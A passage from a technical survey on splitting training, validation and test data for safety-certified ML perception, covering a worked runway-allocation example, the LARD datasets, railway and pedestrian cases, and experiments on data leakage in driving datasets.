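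*Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) uses a similar programme for biological data. The method groups the data into clusters, assigns each cluster to one subset and minimises the similarity between subsets. In one test, about 50 clusters were enough for good splits, and using more than 150 brought no improvement. Minimising similarity between subsets could also keep two parallel runways at the same airport in one subset, even though they have different names.

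Their limits need tightening for certification. Each subset, and each class within it, can fall short of its target by a chosen percentage. With a 10% allowance, 27 rainy-night test images would be accepted when the target is 30. The limits also don't directly cap a subset's size, so if the other two subsets each fall short by 10%, the test set can grow from 15% of the data to 23.5%.

### Why the problem is hard in general

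Onn (2021), in *The Complexity of Vector Partition*, studies a general form of this problem, in which each item has a list of counts and a division's score depends on the totals in each part. He shows that it is NP-hard even with one count and two parts, so no known method is fast for every case. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two parts with equal sums, which *Oscillator Formulations of Many NP Problems* (2025) identifies as one of the 21 problems in a classic paper by Richard Karp.

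The counts 80, 60, 40 and 20 divide equally, because 80 + 20 = 60 + 40. If the third runway had 50 images and the fourth 10, no equal division would exist. This is easy to check with four numbers, but each additional runway doubles the number of possible divisions. The problem that Joeres and colleagues solve is hard for another reason, which is that finding the split with the least similarity between subsets is NP-hard even if all items are the same size.

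Onn also shows that the number of steps grows only as a power of the number of items if the numbers of subsets and counts are fixed and the counts are small. But for three subsets and four counts, his general formula includes the number of runways to the 16th power. For 60 runways, that factor alone is about 3 × 10²⁸, nearly as large as the number of possible allocations. These results describe the worst case, so a solver may still handle 60 runways easily.

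The number of items matters more in practice. *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, a review of work in chemistry, reports that an exact method for splitting individual molecules becomes impractical beyond 50,000 of them. Joeres and colleagues avoid this by allocating clusters instead of individual molecules. Similarly, keeping each runway whole in the invented problem reduces the number of items to allocate from 12,000 to 60.

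### Ten runways by hand

Suppose the developers first try the method on ten of the 60 runways, including the four with rainy nights.

| Runway | Images | Rainy day | Dry night | Rainy night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 280 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 240 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 180 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 160 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 260 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| F | 220 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 200 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
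| H | 180 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 160 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| J | 120 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 240 | 200 |

The validation and test sets must each have 280 to 320 images. For each of the three conditions in the table, the training set needs at least 100 images, the validation set 20 and the test set 30.

Any two of runways A to D have at least 340 images together, which is too many for the validation or test set. Each of those sets must therefore have exactly one of the four. Neither can have B, because its 240 images are too few and adding even the smallest other runway makes 360, so B goes to the training set.

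The test set can't use runway D, which has only 20 images of rainy nights. It can't use runway A either, because A would fill the set by itself and has only 20 images of dry nights. That leaves runway C. With C, the test set needs another 100 to 140 images, and only runway J fits.

The validation set must use A or D. If it used A, the training set would have only B and D, with 80 images of rainy nights instead of 100. The validation set therefore uses D, and it needs another 120 to 160 images. J is already in the test set, so the only choice is runway I. The remaining runways go to training.

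| Subset | Runways | Images | Rainy day | Dry night | Rainy night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A, B, E, F, G, H | 1,380 | 240 | 120 | 140 |
| Validation | D, I | 320 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Test | C, J | 300 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

This is the only valid split among 59,049 possible allocations. Assigning each runway at random with 70/15/15 probabilities would produce it about once in 17,000 attempts.

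Iterative stratification would miss it because, unlike a solver, the method never reconsiders an earlier choice. Suppose the developers apply it to whole runways, taking those with the most images of each condition first. It puts A and B in training and divides C and D between the other two subsets. If C goes to the test set, the method later adds runway I, bringing the test set to 340 images, and leaves D as the only runway in the validation set, with 160 images. If D goes to the test set, that set has too few images of rainy nights.

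If the validation and test sets each had to have exactly 300 images, no split would pass, because D would need a runway with 140 images to complete the validation set. Even the valid split provides little evidence about rainy nights, since all 40 of its rainy-night test images come from two approaches to runway C.

### When no split exists

The developers should first find out which requirements conflict. Many solvers can report a small set of requirements that can't all be met at once. If the cause is a size limit chosen for convenience, widening it does almost no harm. A shortage of groups is more serious. For example, if only runways A and B had images of rainy nights, the three-group limit would rule out any valid split.

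The most direct remedy is to collect more images. A third runway with two rainy-night approaches could supply the test set, leaving A and B for training and validation. Two approaches to a new runway help more than two more approaches to A or B, which would add images but no new group. Collecting them requires extra flights, labelling and a wait for suitable weather.

Merging cells is easy but weakens the claim. The developers could combine rain and snow at night into "night with precipitation", which might occur at five runways. The test set could then meet its requirement with snow alone, which would provide little evidence of performance in rain. To limit the loss, they can require all the pairs within a combination of three or four parameters instead of the full combination. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that most software failures involve only a few parameters,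 though this may not hold for a detector. It also describes a measure of the combinations that one dataset contains and another lacks, which can reveal test conditions missing from training. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues used combinatorial coverage to select both training and test sets of handwritten digits.

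Developers need to justify using finer groups. If they kept approaches whole instead of runways, A and B would provide seven groups. But the test would then measure performance on new approaches to familiar runways, and its result could overstate performance on unfamiliar ones. This is easier to justify if the system will only be approved for runways in its training data. Joeres and colleagues warn that keeping test items dissimilar from training items makes the result too pessimistic when the data in service will resemble the training data. That justification would not apply to a landing system intended for any runway in Europe.

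Synthetic images help less than one might expect from their number. *DreamTraj* (2026), which trains a model on recorded and generated videos, groups each recorded clip with every video generated from it, so its 5,038 samples form only 2,982 groups. By that rule, adding artificial rain to night images of runway A produces no new group, but adding it to night images of runway E does. The developers could use such images for training and keep the real rainy nights at A and B for validation and testing. They would then have to show that artificial rain affects the detector much as real rain does. If it doesn't, the detector may perform poorly on the real images.

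The last option is to narrow the ODD. According to Cappi and colleagues, one way to gain confidence in a system's data is to set operating rules that restrict where the system may be used. If the landing system may not operate on rainy nights, the specification no longer requires images of them. The airline then cannot use the system in those conditions, and someone, or another system, must recognise when it is both dark and raining and prevent its use.

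### Does choosing a split bias the test?

A solver that uses only the recorded conditions can't favour splits on which a particular detector happens to do well, even when it compares millions of candidates, because it has no information about any detector's errors. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021) allows a splitting rule to depend on such background variables, and shows that the final inference is free of selection bias if the earlier choices used only the part of the data reserved for them.

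But if the developers train a detector on each of several splits and keep the split with the best test result, each extra split gives them another chance to pass by luck, just as repeated tests on fresh images would. Splits of the same 60 runways overlap, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Bias can also enter without a trained detector. An engineer who knows that runway C has unusually bright lights could adjust the size limits until C goes to the test set. The recorded conditions would look balanced, and no one could tell from the counts why C was put there.

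The usual statistical bounds rely on the test images being a random sample of service conditions, but even in an honest search, a solver that always returns the best-balanced split doesn't sample at random. Where many splits pass, the developers can choose one at random. In the ten-runway example they can't do this, so the rainy-night result depends on assuming that runway C is typical.

The developers should write down the groups, requirements and allocation settings before anyone trains a model, so that nobody can choose a split by its test result. They should also write down what they will change first if no split meets the requirements. *Model validation in machine learning* similarly recommends committing to decisions in advance. Fixing the rule also answers an old objection to random splitting, that different people can analyse the same data by the same method and get different answers.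 Vovk (2020) quotes this objection from the statistician David Cox in *A note on data splitting with e-values*.

A team that records its seed could still have tried 100 seeds and chosen the one it liked. To prevent this, the team could agree the splitting rule with the authority first and then take the seed from a number neither controls, such as the next national lottery draw. If a prototype detector already exists, the rule should also put every runway used to train it in the training set.

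## Datasets built to a specification: runways, railway signals and pedestrians

Researchers from Airbus, Scalian, ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry made LARD, a public dataset for detecting runways from a landing aircraft. Unlike the invented developers, who had to divide the images they already had, these researchers could generate new ones. They rendered most of the pictures from satellite images in Google Earth Studio, so an unusual camera position was as easy to render as a common one. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset. Cappi and colleagues then used it to show how developers could derive data requirements from an ODD and check them, and Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) released a much larger version in *LARD 2.0*.

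### The approach cone

LARD's ODD starts from the positions and attitudes that an aircraft may have while landing, called the approach cone, rather than from the image. Yaw is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's, pitch is how far the nose points up or down, and roll is how far the aircraft banks.

| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 metres before the threshold |
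| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side | Up to 3° either side |
| Yaw | Up to 10° either way | Up to 24°, or 18.5° in the last 2,500 metres |
| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way | Up to 30°, then 15°, then 10° as the runway gets closer |

The new cone has a narrower range for the lateral angle but wider ranges for most of the other angles, although Bougacha and colleagues describe it as tighter. A test set that covered the original cone would therefore not fully cover the new one.

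The original ODD also requires the whole runway to be visible, which seems to conflict with its distance range. Ducoffe and colleagues measure distance from the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the threshold. Taken literally, the minimum of 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) puts the aircraft about 150 metres past the threshold, where a forward-facing camera can't see the runway's near corners. Counting images would not reveal this kind of problem, so data validation is supposed to catch it. LARD 2.0 avoids it by stopping 280 metres before the threshold.

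The ODD also requires the runway to have a "piano", the row of stripes painted at the threshold, and the aircraft to be in the approach cone of only one runway. LARD 2.0 drops the approach-cone condition because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

### From flight geometry to pixels

A detector receives pixels, so Cappi and colleagues translate the cone into properties of the image. The generator does the same calculation to draw the labels:

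1. Take the latitude, longitude and altitude of the runway's four corners and of the camera.
2. Use the extrinsic matrix, which contains the camera's position and rotation, to express each corner as X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead.
3. Use the intrinsic matrix, which describes the lens and sensor, to convert these into pixels. The corner appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the image centre and fY/Z pixels below it, where f is the focal length in pixels.

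LARD 2.0's images are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, so the focal length f is about 887 pixels. The near edge of a runway 45 metres wide then appears about 7 pixels wide from 6,000 metres and about 140 pixels wide from 280 metres. The apparent width changes faster at shorter distances, so images spread evenly over distance are not spread evenly over apparent size. In the farther half of the range, the near edge is at most 13 pixels wide.

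This may help to explain why the original dataset has only a few images with large boxes, a weakness that Cappi and colleagues found. They warn that it could bias training for when the aircraft is close to the runway. Such a dataset could still meet a specification that prescribes only distance, so the specification should also prescribe the size of the runway in the image.

Cappi and colleagues also list the things a person would use to recognise a runway, because geometry doesn't cover what else is in the picture. Primary concepts, such as the four-sided shape and the main markings, are essential. Secondary concepts, such as the control tower or tyre marks, help but may be absent. Tertiary concepts, such as mountains, water and the colour of the vegetation, should make no difference. If training and test images came from the same airports, a detector that relied on a familiar lake could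 still pass. Testing on images from new airports would be more likely to expose that reliance.

### The four data quality requirements

Cappi and colleagues set four DQRs for LARD, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Source suitability** requires the generator's images to be close enough to what a real camera would record. Checking this means comparing synthetic images with real ones, which they leave to future work.

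The generator's limits were also the reason for the clear-daylight restriction mentioned earlier, which the team passed back to the system-level ODD. This is legitimate if the aircraft's approval has the same limit, but it means that the limits of an image source determined the conditions in which the system may fly. Adding Microsoft Flight Simulator removed the technical obstacle, but Bougacha and colleagues kept the restriction in 2026 because they wanted to compare all five of their image sources, and some of them still can't show night or bad weather. Both versions have the restriction, so neither version's synthetic images can support a claim about rainy nights.

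**Completeness.** The team plotted the aircraft's positions in three dimensions and the airports on a world map. The training positions fill the cone, while the smaller synthetic test set "covers a variety of positions" in it. This is a weaker claim than covering the cone, and the team reports no count of empty regions.

**Representativeness.** The team checked this by comparing the training set with the test set.

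**Accuracy** requires labels that are precise enough for the task. Cappi and colleagues consider this requirement met because the software projects the runway corners into each image automatically, but any error in the corner coordinates carries over into the labels. Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database whose corner positions were usually wrong by a few metres, and found that the same coordinates could appear in slightly different places in each image source. An error of 3 metres moves a corner by about 10 pixels when the runway is 280 metres away.

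They corrected the coordinates separately for each source. Their program took a picture from directly above each threshold, used a detector trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures to find the piano (the striped threshold marking), and converted its lower corners back into coordinates. A mistake in a runway's coordinates would affect every image of that runway from that source, so inspectors should check labels from as many runways as possible, rather than many images from a few.

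None of the four DQRs concerns the independence of the subsets. LARD deals with that through the tasks it sets for the detector.

### How LARD divides its images

| Subset | Images | Runways | Airports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, synthetic | 14,433 | 32 | 16 |
| Test, synthetic | 2,221 | 79 | 40 |
| Test, real | 103 | 38 | 36 |

Ducoffe and colleagues do not define a validation set. They give the test total as 2,315 images, but its two parts add up to 2,324. The difference is too small to affect a result, but an auditor would want to know which nine images account for it.

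The test set has only 14% of the images but more than twice as many runways as the training set. Each training runway has about 450 images, and each runway in the synthetic test set has about 28. This suits both training and testing, because extra views of the same runway add variety to the training data but do little to increase the effective sample size of a test.

The synthetic test images come from airports that don't appear in training, but some of the real test images show runways that do, because five runways were deliberately included in both sets. A detector trains on synthetic images of these five runways and is tested on real footage of them, which shows how well it copes with the change from synthetic to real images. This is a reasonable experiment, but it gives little information about how the detector would perform at new airports. A single miss rate for all 2,324 images would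 combine performance at new airports with performance on real footage of familiar runways.

Anyone who needs a validation set has to take it from the training images, and should move all of an airport's images together so that related images stay in the same set. But holding back three of the 16 airports would remove nearly a fifth of the scenery from training.

Grouping by runway name might not be enough either. LARD appears to count each landing direction as a separate runway, since it counts 32 runways at 16 single-runway airports, and LARD 2.0's example file lists Toulouse's two strips as 14L, 14R, 32L and 32R. Runways 14R and 32L are the same strip seen from opposite ends. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector would be tested on a strip it had been trained on, even though the two sets shared no runway name.

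LARD 2.0 solves this problem by splitting by airport. Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite images, leaving 260 airports with close to 980 runways. They assigned about half the airports to training and half to testing. Five image sources render the same aircraft positions, and splitting by airport also keeps the five versions of each scene in the same set. There is still no separate validation set, but according to a footnote, the engineer may also use the training half for validation.

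The larger number of airports makes the test stronger evidence. Suppose an airport counts as a failure if the detector misses any runway there, and the detector misses none in the test. With 40 independent airports, up to 7.2% of similar airports could still be failures, at 95% confidence. With 130, the figure falls to 2.3%. "Similar" here means busy and well photographed, because the selection removed airports with poor imagery even though aircraft land there too.

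### Comparing training with test

To check representativeness, Cappi and colleagues assume that the test set is a faithful picture of the image-level ODD and compare the training set with it by eye. They use several plots:

- **Runway position.** The centres of the runways are mostly near the middle of the image in both sets. The pitch range keeps them away from the top and bottom.
- **Box shape.** Most boxes in both sets have a height between 0.5 and 1.5 times their width.
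- **Box filling.** In both sets, most runways fill between 20% and 80% of their box.
- **Box area.** The two distributions are roughly the same, and the vast majority of boxes are larger than 25 by 25 pixels.

These plots show that the two sets resemble each other, but not that either resembles real landings, because nothing independent tests the assumption about the test set. The same generator made nearly all of both sets, so if it placed too few aircraft to the left of the centreline, both would have the same gap and the plots would still match. The statistical tests described earlier would make the comparison more precise but wouldn't reveal a gap that both sets share.

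The real images provide a small independent check. Their runways are slightly further towards the bottom right than those in the synthetic images, probably because of where the cameras were in the cockpit. Corners may also be hidden in cockpit footage, although the ODD requires the whole runway to be visible. The real images are therefore a poor test of a system with a nose camera, which the ODD specifies, but the synthetic images would be wrong for a system with a cockpit camera. Under the current ODD, more cockpit footage would add realism in some respects but leave the viewpoint wrong. The downloadable dataset has over 1,800 real images, many more than the 103 in the original paper.

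Distance is harder to compare because the real videos don't record it. The team used the time left before landing instead, assuming that aircraft land at similar speeds. Forty seconds before landing, an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second is 2,400 metres away, and one flying at 75 is 3,000 metres away. The team also rescaled the synthetic distances to fit the same plot, so the plot compares only the shapes of the two distributions and could look the same if every real video had started twice as far away.

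Recorded flights could supply the missing target distribution. Cappi and colleagues suggest building landing scenarios from observed traffic, and LARD 2.0's generator accepts flight paths from ADS-B, the position signals that aircraft broadcast. But neither version of LARD bases its distribution on such records. For the first version, Ducoffe and colleagues drew each parameter from a bell-shaped distribution around the middle of its range. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues drew values evenly across the range, with ten positions for each runway in each of three distance segments.

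Uniform sampling places a third of the aircraft more than 2° off the centreline, which is over 200 metres at a distance of 6,000 metres. Airliners presumably stay much closer on most approaches. LARD 2.0's test half therefore resembles an enriched set more than an operational one, and developers would have to reweight its miss rate before reporting an expected rate in service.

Cleaning may have changed the distribution further. The plan called for about 147,000 images, but about 110,000 remain. Some camera positions were inside a hillside or below the ground, and some runways had missing markings. Airports among mountains may have lost more of their low-approach images than other airports. About 18,000 images remain from Bing Maps and about 26,000 from Flight Simulator, although both used the same list of positions. The two halves share no airports, but Bougacha and colleagues don't publish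 the number of images in each half or compare the halves, so readers can't tell from the paper whether both still follow the specification.

### Training beyond the edge of the ODD

Bougacha and colleagues also tested whether the training set should include runways outside the ODD. They label a runway "Extended ODD" if the aircraft is outside the normal range on any parameter but within twice the limit. They trained one detector to find only runways inside the ODD and another to find both kinds.

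The test half has 8,178 Extended ODD runways. The detector with the narrower training found 4,632 of them, and the one with the wider training found 7,808. When only the 53,610 runways inside the ODD count as targets, the detector with the wider training has a lower mAP, 0.87 compared with 0.97 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Much of this difference arises because the scoring counts a correct box around an Extended ODD runway as a false alarm. When those runways also count as targets, the detector with the wider training scores 0.97 and the other scores 0.91.

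Developers who widen the training set should therefore decide before the test how to score a runway outside the ODD. Bougacha and colleagues propose a version of mAP that uses whichever set of Extended ODD runways gives the detector its best score. This makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but it is too generous for a certification claim because it uses the detector's own output to resolve doubtful cases in the detector's favour.

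In LARD 2.0's other experiment, a detector trained only on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. Synthetic sources are therefore not interchangeable. The same could be true of synthetic and real images, but the experiment couldn't test this because all five sources are synthetic.

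### Railway signals

LARD has images, but its specification is incomplete. The railway case of Picard and colleagues provides a method for writing the specification but no verified dataset. Its model must identify which signal is showing, by day and night, from one colour image and a box around the signal.

Picard and colleagues translate "day and night" into a range of light levels, from X to Y lumen, without giving values for X and Y. They note that it could also mean a range of sun elevations. The two interpretations can conflict, because a train in a tunnel at noon is in low light although the sun is high. The paper also adds train speed and changes in contrast because drivers know these matter. Temperature is its example of a condition that might affect only a model.

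The only check they write out in full compares sun elevations with a prescribed histogram, but it doesn't cover the sun's direction. A low sun can shine into the camera of a train heading towards it, but it is behind the camera of a train going the other way. A test set recorded in one direction could therefore have exactly the right elevations and no glare. Adding the train's heading to the check would be easy if the camera system had recorded it.

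The signals themselves need a distribution too. Under the general standard, each class should appear in the same proportion as in operation, but the standard permits a justified bias towards safety. If stop signals are rare on the chosen route, a proportional test set may provide little evidence about the most dangerous error, reading "stop" as "proceed".

Picard and colleagues give rules for keeping the subsets separate, but no image counts, no split and no result from running the sun-elevation check. Their case shows how to make a requirement checkable, but provides no evidence that a dataset can meet it.

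### Pedestrian braking in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) comes closer to a complete safety argument. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians on rural roads. It is a demonstrator that runs only in a commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and its developers say that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They released the software and its safety case publicly.

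The safety case follows AMLAS and presents all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes. Its subsets are more clearly structured than LARD's, because AMLAS requires the development, internal test and verification data to all meet the data requirements. But AMLAS counts training and validation images together as development data, so it doesn't ensure that the validation images meet a specification of their own.

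Simulator users can generate another pedestrian at dusk for any subset that needs one, whereas the invented developers had to ration runways with rainy nights if they had only four. Extra runs don't automatically create independent groups, though. If the same digital figure walks along the same road in all three subsets, the detector may learn to recognize that particular figure. The number of different figures and landscapes then limits the evidence, just as the number of runways does for the landing system. Even a perfect split would support a claim only about the simulator until someone showed that real pedestrians produce similar results.

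### Pedestrians and vehicles at long range

Most driving datasets began as general research collections, so developers have to check afterwards whether they suit a particular function. In *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (2023), Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz checked whether six of them suit a cruise control that keeps a safe distance, which is a type of advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS).

They calculated how far away the system must detect a stationary object for the car to stop in time. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. With braking of 7 metres per second squared, this is 92.58 metres at 130 km/h (about 36 metres per second), about 55 metres at 100 km/h and about 14 metres at 50 km/h. These are minimum distances for a dry road and an instant reaction. A one-second delay at 130 km/h would add another 36 metres.

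They then counted the labelled objects beyond 92.58 metres.

| Dataset | Roads | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ONCE | Urban, country, motorway | 0 | 0 |
| A2D2 | Urban, country, motorway | 0 | 4 |
| nuScenes | Urban | 6 | 2,464 |
| Lyft Level 5 | Urban | 55 | 1,574 |
| Waymo | Urban | 0 | 0 |
| KITTI | Urban | 0 | 0 |

Together the datasets have only 61 pedestrians at this range, out of about 791,000. Whether this is a defect depends on the ODD. A city system that never exceeds 50 km/h doesn't need to brake for someone 93 metres away. The shortage is more serious in the two datasets with motorways, which have almost no pedestrians at motorway stopping distance.

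The gap exists because Waymo's laser scanners had a range of 75 metres, some annotators skipped objects that covered too few pixels, and distant objects are hard to see in low-resolution images. Newer datasets may do better. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* points to MAN TruckScenes, which includes radar data to cover longer distances ahead of heavy trucks.

No method of splitting could fix this shortage. A 15% test share of Lyft's 55 distant pedestrians would be about eight labels, and several of them may show the same person in successive frames. Diviš and colleagues say that distances should be evenly distributed in both the training and the validation part, but they measure each dataset as a whole. They use the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the objects would have to move to produce an even spread. An even spread differs from an operational distribution, since a camera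 in traffic records more nearby objects than distant ones.

With so few examples, even a poor result is hard to interpret. In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues distinguish a confirmed weakness in the model from a lack of data to judge it. They propose accepting a model in a given condition only if it probably meets its target there. Suppose the target is to find 90% of distant pedestrians, and a detector finds five of the six in nuScenes. If every detection rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 15% chance that the detector meets the target. That is too low to accept the detector but too high to conclude that it falls short, so the developers need more examples of distant pedestrians to tell whether it needs improving.

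Moustafa and colleagues also compare the share of each condition in the training data with its share in the target ODD, rather than in a test set. LARD's plots lack this comparison. However, the paper by Moustafa and colleagues proposes a concept and doesn't verify a complete split.

### The ISO/PAS 8800 worked case

The worked case in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* starts from requirements instead of existing data. It concerns semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and it has three requirements:

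- The real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames.
- The training and validation sets must have at least 10,000 images, all annotated.
- The pedestrian examples must be no more than 70% hidden.

The case turns the last two into precise tests. For the size requirement, sets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 fully annotated images pass, while a set of 9,000 fails, as does a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated. For the pedestrians, 70.0% hidden passes and 70.1% fails. These inputs were invented to test whether the checking procedure works.

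The requirements allow some very weak subsets. The size test uses one total for training and validation, so 10,000 training images and no validation images would pass. The test set could consist of 2,200 consecutive frames, which at ten frames per second is less than four minutes of driving. The limit on hidden pedestrians excludes the hardest examples but doesn't require any difficult ones, so a set in which every pedestrian is in full view would pass. Reviewers are asked to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the case gives no calculation.

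It is stronger on finding hazards that nobody wrote down. Experts use their experience to guess likely errors, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, and create examples in a simulator for the test set. Developers should report results on these examples separately from results on real frames, as with simulated rainy nights.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* lists independence among the properties a dataset should have, but none of the three requirements tests for it. In its review of public datasets, the paper finds partial support for independence in KITTI and none in nuScenes or Waymo. It finds explicit support for correctness and traceability in all three, but only partial support for completeness and representativeness.

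### Which subsets the evidence covers

| Case | Subsets | Evidence about the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LARD | Training and test | Plots compare training with test, but the test set has no independent target |
| LARD 2.0 | Training and test | Separate airports, with no published comparison of the halves |
| Railway signals | All three required | One check for the whole dataset, without results |
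| SMIRK | Development, internal test and verification data | A safety case covering every AMLAS item |
| Audit of driving datasets | None examined separately | Counts for whole datasets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 case | Training with validation, and test | Example checks on invented inputs |

Only SMIRK follows a process that gives each of its data sets a role in the safety argument, though that process combines training and validation data. None of the other cases verifies all three subsets. LARD comes closest to doing so with actual images, but its evidence concerns the training set, and it assumes without checking that the test set meets the specification. Across these cases, the validation set gets the least attention.

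LARD 2.0 has enough airports to fill the gap. Its users could move 30 of the roughly 130 training airports into a validation set, take a target distribution from recorded landings, and compare each of the three sets with that target instead of with one another. They would still need real images from a nose camera to check whether the synthetic images are good enough.

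## What experiments and audits show about related images

LARD 2.0 keeps all of an airport's images in one half of the dataset because a detector may perform better at an airport that was in its training data. Experiments with driving images suggest how large that advantage can be, but most of them also change another factor.

### Six ways to split the same driving images

Babu and colleagues compared six techniques for splitting one industrial dataset of driving sequences, training the same detector, YOLOv7, on each split. The technique based on image similarity gave an mAP of 0.943, the one based on frames gave 0.841, and the one based on objects gave 0.118, the lowest of the six. They concluded that random selection gives the most favourable results, and they judged splits by sequences from different places to be the most objective.

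Leakage explains only part of the gap between 0.943 and 0.118, because each technique also changes which images are in the test set. A score can fall because the new test images are harder or because the training set lacks something they contain. If the object-based split left few training examples of the objects in the test set, the score of 0.118 mostly reflects that shortage.

A follow-up by Babu, Pandey and colleagues, *Exploring Image Similarity-Based Splitting Techniques in Automotive Perception Systems* (2024), compared four similarity measures for making the training and test sets as alike as possible. Splits based on the meaning of the images, rather than their appearance, raised the detector's scores by 12–47%. The researchers treat this as an improvement, because both sets then cover more seasons and lighting conditions. But these splits also tend to put images that look alike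 in different sets, so some of the gain could be leakage. Babu's thesis, *Handling Data Leakage in Automotive Datasets for Object Detection* (2025), reports the gain and warns that even modest overlap can inflate a score. Developers could separate the effect of better coverage from that of leakage by testing every detector on one further set of images, from places that none of the splits used.

### Leaking test images on purpose

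*D-LeDe* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) varied the training set while keeping the test set fixed. The researchers used Cirrus, a public dataset of 6,285 images in seven driving sequences from different parts of Silicon Valley. They trained on five sequences and tested on the other two, which contain 1,790 images. They then copied a random 10% of the test images into the training set, removed the same number of training images, and retrained YOLOv7. They increased the share of copied test images in steps of 10%, and repeated each step ten times with different random selections. Recall, in the last column, is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds.

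| Test images copied into training | mAP | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.486 | 0.469 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.563 |
| 20% | 0.701 | 0.628 |
| 50% | 0.760 | 0.680 |
| 100% | 0.835 | 0.800 |

Memorising the copied images can explain only part of the rise. If the detector had found every object in the copied 20% and done no better on the rest, recall would have been about 0.575, but it was 0.628. The copied frames must also have helped the detector find objects in other frames from the same two sequences.

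The result comes from one detector and only two test sequences. The copied frames also added roads that were missing from the detector's training data, and other images of those roads might have helped too. Even so, the detector would not have that advantage in a new place.

The researchers used this pattern to design a leakage check for existing splits. An engineer copies 10% and then 20% of the test images into the training set, and if mAP rises by no more than 5% at a step, the split probably had leakage already. They tried the check on KITTI, using the first 5,231 labelled images for training and the remaining 2,250 for testing. The mAP rose only from 0.852 to 0.856 and then to 0.866, so they concluded that the split had leakage.

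Under this rule, an easy test can be mistaken for a leaking one. Two rises of more than 5% from 0.852 would take the mAP above 0.939, but the detector reached only 0.921 with every test image copied, so it could not have passed, whatever the reason for its high starting score. Inspecting the images provides better evidence. In an earlier version of the study, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), Babu, Pandey and colleagues went through the KITTI images by hand and found many training images that looked almost identical to several test images. One such pair is files 17 and 6279. The file numbers evidently don't follow the order of recording, so putting the first 70% of the files in training doesn't split them by time.

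### Splitting by time or by scene

A true split by time can also leave related images in both the training and test sets. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three splits for a task other than detection, separating the colours of surfaces from the light falling on them. The score for surface colours was 17.65 dB when frames were split at random, 17.28 dB when the model trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 dB when whole scenes were held back for testing. Splitting by time therefore removed only about a quarter of the gap between the random and whole-scene scores. The paper's explanation is that characters, materials and lighting persist throughout a scene.

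These differences may be larger or smaller for detectors, but the same mechanism probably applies, as in the earlier example of one approach divided between the training and test sets. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes a similar problem in VisDrone, a benchmark for detecting objects from drones. Neighbouring video frames can end up in different subsets, so a detector can score well by memorising the background.

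### Geographic overlap in map prediction

Even when each drive is kept whole, two drives along the same street can go to different subsets. Lilja and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured this in two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They studied map prediction, in which a model uses the car's cameras, and sometimes its laser scanner, to draw the surrounding lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings.

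They counted a test sample as overlapping if it was within 5 metres of a training sample. They then drew new boundaries so that the subsets covered different streets in the same cities, and also tried holding back whole cities. The scores are for MapTRv2, one of the models they retrained, and use a version of mAP that runs from 0 to 100 and compares lines instead of boxes.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
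| --- | --- | --- |
| Test samples near a training sample, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| Test samples near a training sample, new streets | 1.1% | 0% |
| mAP, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| mAP, new streets | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| mAP, new cities (average of several splits) | 21.4 | 45.5 |

The validation sets overlapped with the training sets about as much, at 79.4% for nuScenes and 45.0% for Argoverse 2. Switching to new streets lowered the scores of the tested models of this type by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2.

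Two further observations suggest that the models had memorised the streets. One model trained on the original split correctly drew a side road that was hidden in every camera image. When the researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its mAP rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, where training and test streets overlap, but by at most 0.7 points on the new streets.

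Overlap can also mislead developers who use the validation set to choose a design. Adding depth estimation to MapTRv2's training raised its score by about three points on the original nuScenes split, but brought no significant gain on streets absent from the training set. But the ranking of the complete models stayed largely the same, as rankings did in the studies of repeated testing.

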